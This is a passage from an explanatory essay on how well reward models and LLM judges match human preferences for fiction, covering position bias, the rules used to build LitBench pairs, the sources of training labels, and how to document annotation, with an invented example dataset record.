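The nearly identical English rows for two of the ordinary reward models matter less. If one of those models had really scored 62.6%, as high as the best of the four, the overall average would rise only from 52.7% to 54.7%. But the average combines quite different results. One model scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be luck, so the team can't accurately describe all of these models as no better than chance.

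The 81.8% also sets a limit on how many labels could be meaningless. A model can match only about half of a set of random labels, so if it matched every meaningful one, a score of 81.8% would mean that 36% of the labels were random. The true share is probably lower, since no model is likely to match every meaningful label. For the Chinese pairs, where the same model scored 73.3%, the limit is a much weaker 53%.

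The team also emphasises how much accuracy varies by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 80% of the labels for English poems and 35% for scripts. These percentages imply only 25 pairs of poems and about 23 of scripts. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% on the scripts, but they all judged the same few pairs, so a handful of odd labels would have lowered every score.

The judges that Chen and colleagues tested did only slightly better than the earlier ones. They averaged 57.7%, and 57.8% when given a written rubric. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results may understate what an LLM judge can do now.

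Much of the error came from the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its first choice on 79% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. A judge that contradicts itself is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58% overall, but if ties and failed answers were rare, it matched the labels on about 72% of the pairs where it kept its choice. A developer who uses an LLM judge should therefore ask for every verdict in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie.

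*LitBench* shows how much the rule for making pairs can matter. Fein and colleagues used only stories with at least ten votes. The winner needed a lead of at least 25% of its own votes, and it had to be the newer story, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. In 65% of the resulting pairs the winner was also the longer story, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. A small reward model trained on over a million pairs without the length correction reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories, and one trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached 65%. Both did worse than the same model trained on the 43,827 carefully chosen pairs.

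Some of the remaining labels are weak. The narrowest win allowed is 14 votes to 10, and 24 people voting at random between two equally good stories would produce a split at least that uneven 54% of the time. Fein and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit's users tend to be male, educated and middle-aged, so a high score shows that a model has learned what this audience rewards.

In *StoryAlign*, several existing reward models did worse than guessing, and one picked the preferred story only 15% of the time. That can't be luck on 1,133 items, so the model must systematically reward something more common in the rejected stories. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tend to favour stories by language models, but when an item includes a human story, that story is always labelled as the preferred one.

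Few of the labels used to train the 75.0% model came from people comparing stories. About 6,000 of the roughly 100,000 training pairs were labelled using readership figures from a Chinese website. About 30,000 paired a human story with a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, and the original counted as the winner. In another 10,000, the winner came from a model that had seen how the human author continued the story. A language model chose the winner in most of the rest. The team checked the assumptions behind the damaged stories and the continuations on only 20 examples each. When the team started from Llama instead of Qwen, the same data produced a reward model that scored 61.4%, so the data alone doesn't explain the 75.0%.

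Future tests could make such results easier to interpret by reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and divided pairs. A model that does well on the unanimous pairs and near 50% on the divided ones may have learned the standard that readers share. A model that does moderately well on both could have the same average accuracy.

### Documenting the dataset

A file that lists only the winning texts shows none of these choices, so other people can use the data properly only if the project describes them. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers describe such choices. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025.

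| Detail | Tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Access to the guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

On 72 tasks that people had also coded, Gemini agreed with the final human answers about as well as two people agreed with each other (alpha of 0.61 and 0.59). Its alpha was 0.69 for training but only 0.38 for the type of recruitment, so the 18.7% for training is probably more dependable than the 90.4% for recruitment. When a detail is missing, readers can't tell whether the team skipped the step or just didn't report it.

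Papers on subjective language, including humour, weren't consistently better documented than others, although annotators' backgrounds matter more when the language is subjective. Papers that used people to evaluate a model reported less than papers that built a dataset. Reporting didn't clearly jump after conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, perhaps because practice was already improving.

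Kunilovskaya and colleagues want every paper to report annotators' recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency and pay, along with quality checks, guidelines, and the numbers of annotators and items. For subjective tasks, they add annotators' age, gender, country and politics where relevant, but warn against collecting sensitive details without a good reason. Because their list has to cover every kind of annotation, a story project should also record the exact question annotators answered, their reading habits and what happened to divided votes.

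The following record is for an invented project that collects readers' own views of short stories:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Train and test reward models for short fiction. Not suitable for ranking professional writers or for judging poetry. |
| Texts | 1,050 pairs of English stories, 600 to 900 words, by two language models. Exact model versions, settings and prompts in a separate file. |
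| Question | "Which of these stories would you rather have read?" No ties allowed. Story order shuffled. |
| Readers | 42 general readers, 14 each in Ireland, Nigeria and India. 23 women and 17 men, with two who preferred not to say. 15 aged 18–34, 15 aged 35–54, 12 aged 55 or over. |
| Language and reading | All fluent in English; 19 usually read fiction in another language. 31 read at least one novel in the past year. |
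| Recruitment | Libraries and evening classes in four cities. 71 people tested, 46 passed, 42 took part. |
| Screening | Questions about one story and four pairs with an obvious fault. No test of agreement with staff. |
| Training | 30 minutes on the screen and the question. No examples of better or worse stories. |
| Pay | $18 an hour, including screening and training. $8,568 for the judgements. |
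| Votes | Six per pair, two from each country. 150 pairs per reader, plus 20 repeats at least a week later in reversed order. |
| Splits | 6–0: 190 pairs. 5–1: 290. 4–2: 330. 3–3: 240. |
| Agreement | Two readers agree on 60% of pairs (kappa 0.21, with stories labelled left and right). Readers repeated 78% of their own choices. |
| Filtering | No votes removed. Two readers repeated fewer than 12 of 20 choices, and their votes carry a flag. Removing them would break 61 ties, create two and reverse no winner. |
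| Labels | Main file: every vote, with reader number and country. Second file: majority winners for the 810 pairs without a tie. |
| AI use | Readers agreed not to use it. Staff discussed three recent choices with each reader by phone and found no sign of it. |
| Consent | Covers research and commercial training. Readers could withdraw until 1 September 2026; nobody did. |
| Known gaps | No readers under 18 and few without secondary education. Both models write in a similar polished style. |

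A developer can use the record to decide whether the data fits a purpose. Someone building a product for Nigeria could look through the 2,100 Nigerian votes for preferences that recur across many pairs, but two votes per pair are too few to show what Nigerian readers think of any particular story. The 78% for repeated choices also makes the low kappa less alarming.

The main file gives each reader's country but not their age or gender, which appear in the record only as totals. With 14 readers per country, a combination of all three could identify someone. The project could offer the full details to researchers who sign an agreement not to try to identify readers.

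The record also needs a version number. If the project later removes the two flagged readers, anyone who trained a model on the earlier file should be able to see which labels changed and recover the old ones.
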